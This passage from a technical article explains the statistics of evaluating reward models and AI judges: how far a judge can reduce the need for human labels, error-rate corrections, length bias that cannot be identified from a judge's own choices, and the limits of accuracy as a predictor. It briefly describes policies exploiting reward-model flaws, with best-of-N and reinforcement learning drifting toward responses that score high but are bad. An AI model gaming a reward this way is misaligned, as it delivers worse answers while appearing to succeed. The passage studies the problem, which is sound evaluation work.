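More pool pairs reduce the noise in the judge's average score, but measuring the judge's average error requires human labels. Once the noise is small, a larger pool makes almost no difference.

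When the developer wants a policy's win rate, and both the judge and people choose each side half the time, the correlation is twice the judge's agreement rate minus one. A judge that agrees with people on 75% of pairs therefore has a correlation of 0.5, and one that agrees on 85% has 0.7. In *Do More Predictions Improve Statistical Inference?* (2026), GPT-5.2 agreed with 68% of human choices in a public dataset of chatbot comparisons. If the models compared were evenly matched, adding a judge with that agreement rate would make 1,000 human labels as informative as about 1,160. Arawjo recommends using a judge only if ρ² is at least about 0.4, and considers one below 0.2 too poor to use. These thresholds correspond to multipliers of 1.67 and 1.25.

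### When the judge is no better than the model it evaluates

Dorner, Nastl and Hardt (2024) prove in *Limits to scalable evaluation at the frontier* that a judge no more accurate than the evaluated model can at most halve the number of human labels needed. For a reward model, "no more accurate" means that the judge predicts people's choices no better than the reward model does. The theorem assumes that every score is either 0 or 1, that people label a random sample, and that the judge's scores match the human ones at least half the time. It also assumes that the estimate is unbiased and uses only the scores, not the content of the prompts.

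Suppose the evaluated model is right 90% of the time and the judge's scores match the human ones 90% of the time. The judge then makes as many mistakes as the model does, and the saving depends on what kind they are:

| Judge's behaviour | Multiplier on human labels |
|---|---|
| Catches every error and wrongly rejects as many correct answers | 1.80 |
| Catches half the errors and wrongly rejects as many correct answers as it misses errors | 1.25 |
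| Accepts everything | 1 |

The multiplier in the first row approaches 2 as the evaluated model's errors become rarer. The last row shows that a high agreement rate doesn't guarantee any saving in labels.

Without human labels, a weak judge can also rank a better reward model below a worse one. Suppose the judge predicts 70% of people's choices. One reward model is right on all of those pairs and on another 10% of the total, while a better one is right on all of them and on another 20%. The first agrees with the judge on 90% of pairs and the second on 80%, because a model loses agreement whenever it is right and the judge is wrong. Dorner and colleagues prove that in cases like this, even the best correction for the judge's errors makes each human label worth at most 1.125 labels used without the judge.

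If a stronger judge makes a fraction ε of the evaluated model's errors, the limit rises to 2/ε, so a judge with half as many errors could cut the number of labels to a quarter at best. A judge can be stronger than the model when judging is easier than the task itself, or when the developer has plenty of data to train a specialised judge. The limit also doesn't apply when a policy wins half its comparisons and the judge agrees with people more than half the time. But the formula for ρ still applies, and such a judge has to agree with people on more than 85% of pairs to save more than half the labels.

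Dorner and colleagues calculated the largest possible saving in labels from the correlations they measured. When GPT-4 judged six chatbots on a set of instructions, the saving never reached a factor of two. On MMLU, a multiple-choice test of knowledge, it exceeded two only when top models judged the much weaker Llama 2 7B. Savings increased when the judge gave probabilities instead of definite answers, but stayed below two for the strongest models. These judges are now old, but the theorem depends on the judge's accuracy relative to the evaluated model, so it also applies to a new judge and a new reward model of similar accuracy.

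### Reporting results from an AI judge

Another correction uses the judge's two error rates, as doctors do with an imperfect medical test. Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2026), in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*, estimate the judge's sensitivity q₁, the chance that it accepts a response that people accept, and its specificity q₀, the chance that it rejects one that people reject. If the judge accepts a share p̂ of all responses, the corrected share is

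$$\hat\theta=\frac{\hat p+q_0-1}{q_0+q_1-1}$$

With q₁ = 0.9 and q₀ = 0.7, the judge's scores give a share of 60% when the true share is 50%, and 84% when it is 90%. The formula recovers the true share, but estimating q₀ and q₁ takes human labels. With 200 human labels, split evenly between accepted and rejected responses, and unlimited judge scores, the uncertainty around a true share of 50% is 8.9 points. Using the same 200 labels to measure the share directly reduces the uncertainty to 6.9 points, and the weighted prediction-powered method reduces it to 5.5.

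Chen, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation*, prove that in large samples, even basic prediction-powered inference has a smaller variance than the correction based on error rates, and that no method improves on the weighted version for yes-or-no labels. Lee and colleagues tested their correction with seven judges on human votes from Chatbot Arena, and it did not beat human labels alone with any of them. On AlpacaEval, where judging was easier, it beat human labels alone with GPT-4.1-mini.

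The correction based on error rates is safer when the labelled sample doesn't match the pool. Suppose the true share is 25% in the labelled sample but 50% in the pool, and the judge's error rates are the same in both. Basic prediction-powered inference gives 40%, while the formula above still gives 50%. The formula fails if the error rates change, for example because a new policy writes longer answers and the judge favours length. *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (Fiedler, 2026) shows that using one set of calibration labels for two models can make the worse one look better, with high apparent confidence. A developer comparing a policy before and after training should therefore collect human labels on both versions.

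The correction is still needed when the agreement rate is high. Arawjo ran significance tests directly on judges' scores and found that, for many measures of agreement, false positives were most common when agreement was almost perfect. A small, consistent bias is enough to cause them. If two policies are equally good but the judge's bias adds 2 points to one policy's win rate, the difference over 10,000 comparisons will be about four standard errors.

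*A CaLLM Judge Is a Better Judge* (2026) adjusts an LLM judge's probabilities to match human choices within many groups of answer pairs, such as those where one answer comes from the judge's own model family. This reduced bias and improved the judge's predictions on several preference benchmarks.

### Biases that the judge's own choices cannot reveal

It is tempting to estimate a judge's bias from its own comparisons and subtract it, without any human labels. Xu, Zeng and colleagues (2026), in *When Can You Debias an LLM Judge?*, prove that this is impossible for biases towards a fixed property of a response, such as length. They extend the Bradley-Terry model to

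$$P(a\succ b)=\sigma\big(\theta_a-\theta_b+c(x_a-x_b)+\kappa\big)$$

where θ is quality, x is 1 for an elaborate answer and 0 for a terse one, c is the judge's bias towards elaboration, and κ is its preference for whichever answer comes first. Adding any amount δ to the quality of every elaborate answer and subtracting δ from c leaves every probability unchanged. If the judge favours elaborate answers by 1 point, its choices can't show whether those answers are 1 point better or the judge is biased by 1 point.

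The researchers confirmed this on 48 sets of judge comparisons. Changing c and refitting the qualities never changed how well the model fit, even with 26 times as many comparisons. Any estimate of c therefore came entirely from the statistician's prior assumptions. Unlike c, position bias can be detected by showing the same pair in both orders.

A developer can measure c by writing the same content in a terse and an elaborate version, which have the same θ if elaboration adds nothing of value. If people might prefer the elaborate version, the developer learns how much the judge rewards elaboration but still needs human choices to learn how much it should.

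Xu and colleagues also tested a rule that turns the correction on only if the corrected scores agree with a few trusted labels at least as well as the uncorrected scores do. With ten or more labels, the rule never turned the correction on in 60 sets of answers where length was a real sign of quality. But even with 40 labels, it turned the correction on in only 59% of the cases where the bias was spurious. The check is worth making because the wrong correction does harm. On a set of news summaries where people preferred longer ones, correcting for length lowered the share of top summaries that the judge found from 52% to 43%. The correction helped several cheap judges considerably, out of 15 tested, and made little difference to the strongest.

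### Why accuracy may not predict policy quality

As the outlier model in the introduction showed, a reward model can be fairly accurate and still ruin a policy. A test on random pairs can easily miss the flaw responsible. Suppose one response in 10,000 is bad but gets the highest score because of a flaw in the reward model. A test of 1,000 random pairs contains 2,000 responses, so it has only an 18% chance of including one of these. Best-of-N selection will choose a bad response on about 10% of prompts when it picks from 1,000 responses, and on 63% when it picks from 10,000. Reinforcement learning also pushes a policy toward such responses. A developer could find this flaw with far fewer labels by asking people to compare top-scoring responses with ordinary ones.

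Wen and colleagues tested their reward models with partly reversed labels. The rank correlation between accuracy and the gain in gold reward was 0.75 for best-of-N and 0.61 for PPO, and reward models with similar accuracy often produced quite different policies. The most informative test pairs depended on how hard the method optimises. These pairs matched a middling response with a poor one for best-of-N, and an excellent response with a middling one for PPO.

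Accuracy also depends on which model generated the test responses. Razin and colleagues trained five reward models on different mixtures of the policy's own responses and responses from other models. The table shows three of the five reward models.

| Share of training prompts with the policy's own responses | Accuracy on other models' responses | Accuracy on the policy's responses | Variance of scores on the policy's responses |
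|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 63.0% | 66.0% | 0.63 |
| 50% | 75.8% | 64.0% | 0.56 |
| 0% | 76.2% | 58.7% | 0.31 |

A standard benchmark would rank the last model highest, although it was the least accurate on the responses it had to score during training. Razin and colleagues found that reward models like this trained policies poorly and tended to encourage exploitation of their flaws.

The last two models are almost equally accurate on other models' responses but trained the policy at different speeds. After one pass through the prompts, reward models with higher variance had produced larger rises in the learned reward, without exception. Razin and colleagues prove that the time needed for a given improvement grows at least in proportion to the variance to the power −1/3, so a variance 1,000 times smaller makes this minimum time ten times longer. Accuracy also matters, because a reward model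 can give responses widely different scores and still rank them badly. The average of variance and accuracy correlated at 0.94 with the rise in gold reward, more closely than variance alone, though with so few reward models the difference may be due to chance.

Wen and colleagues, by contrast, found no consistent benefit from testing on the policy's own responses. The results probably differ because the researchers made their reward models differently. Wen and colleagues reversed random labels, which harms a reward model on all kinds of responses, so a test on any of them reveals the damage. The reward models in the other experiment were trained on other models' responses, which leaves a weakness that shows up mainly on the policy's own.

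The best reward model also depends on the policy. Razin and colleagues trained several policies with four public reward models, which scored from 65% to 91% on RewardBench, and different policies improved most with different reward models. The most direct check is therefore to train the intended policy and have people compare its responses with the starting policy's. With 400 comparisons, a win rate near 50% has a margin of error of 4.9 points. But each candidate reward model needs its own training run, and as Wen and colleagues point out, a bad result doesn't show whether the reward model or the training was at fault.
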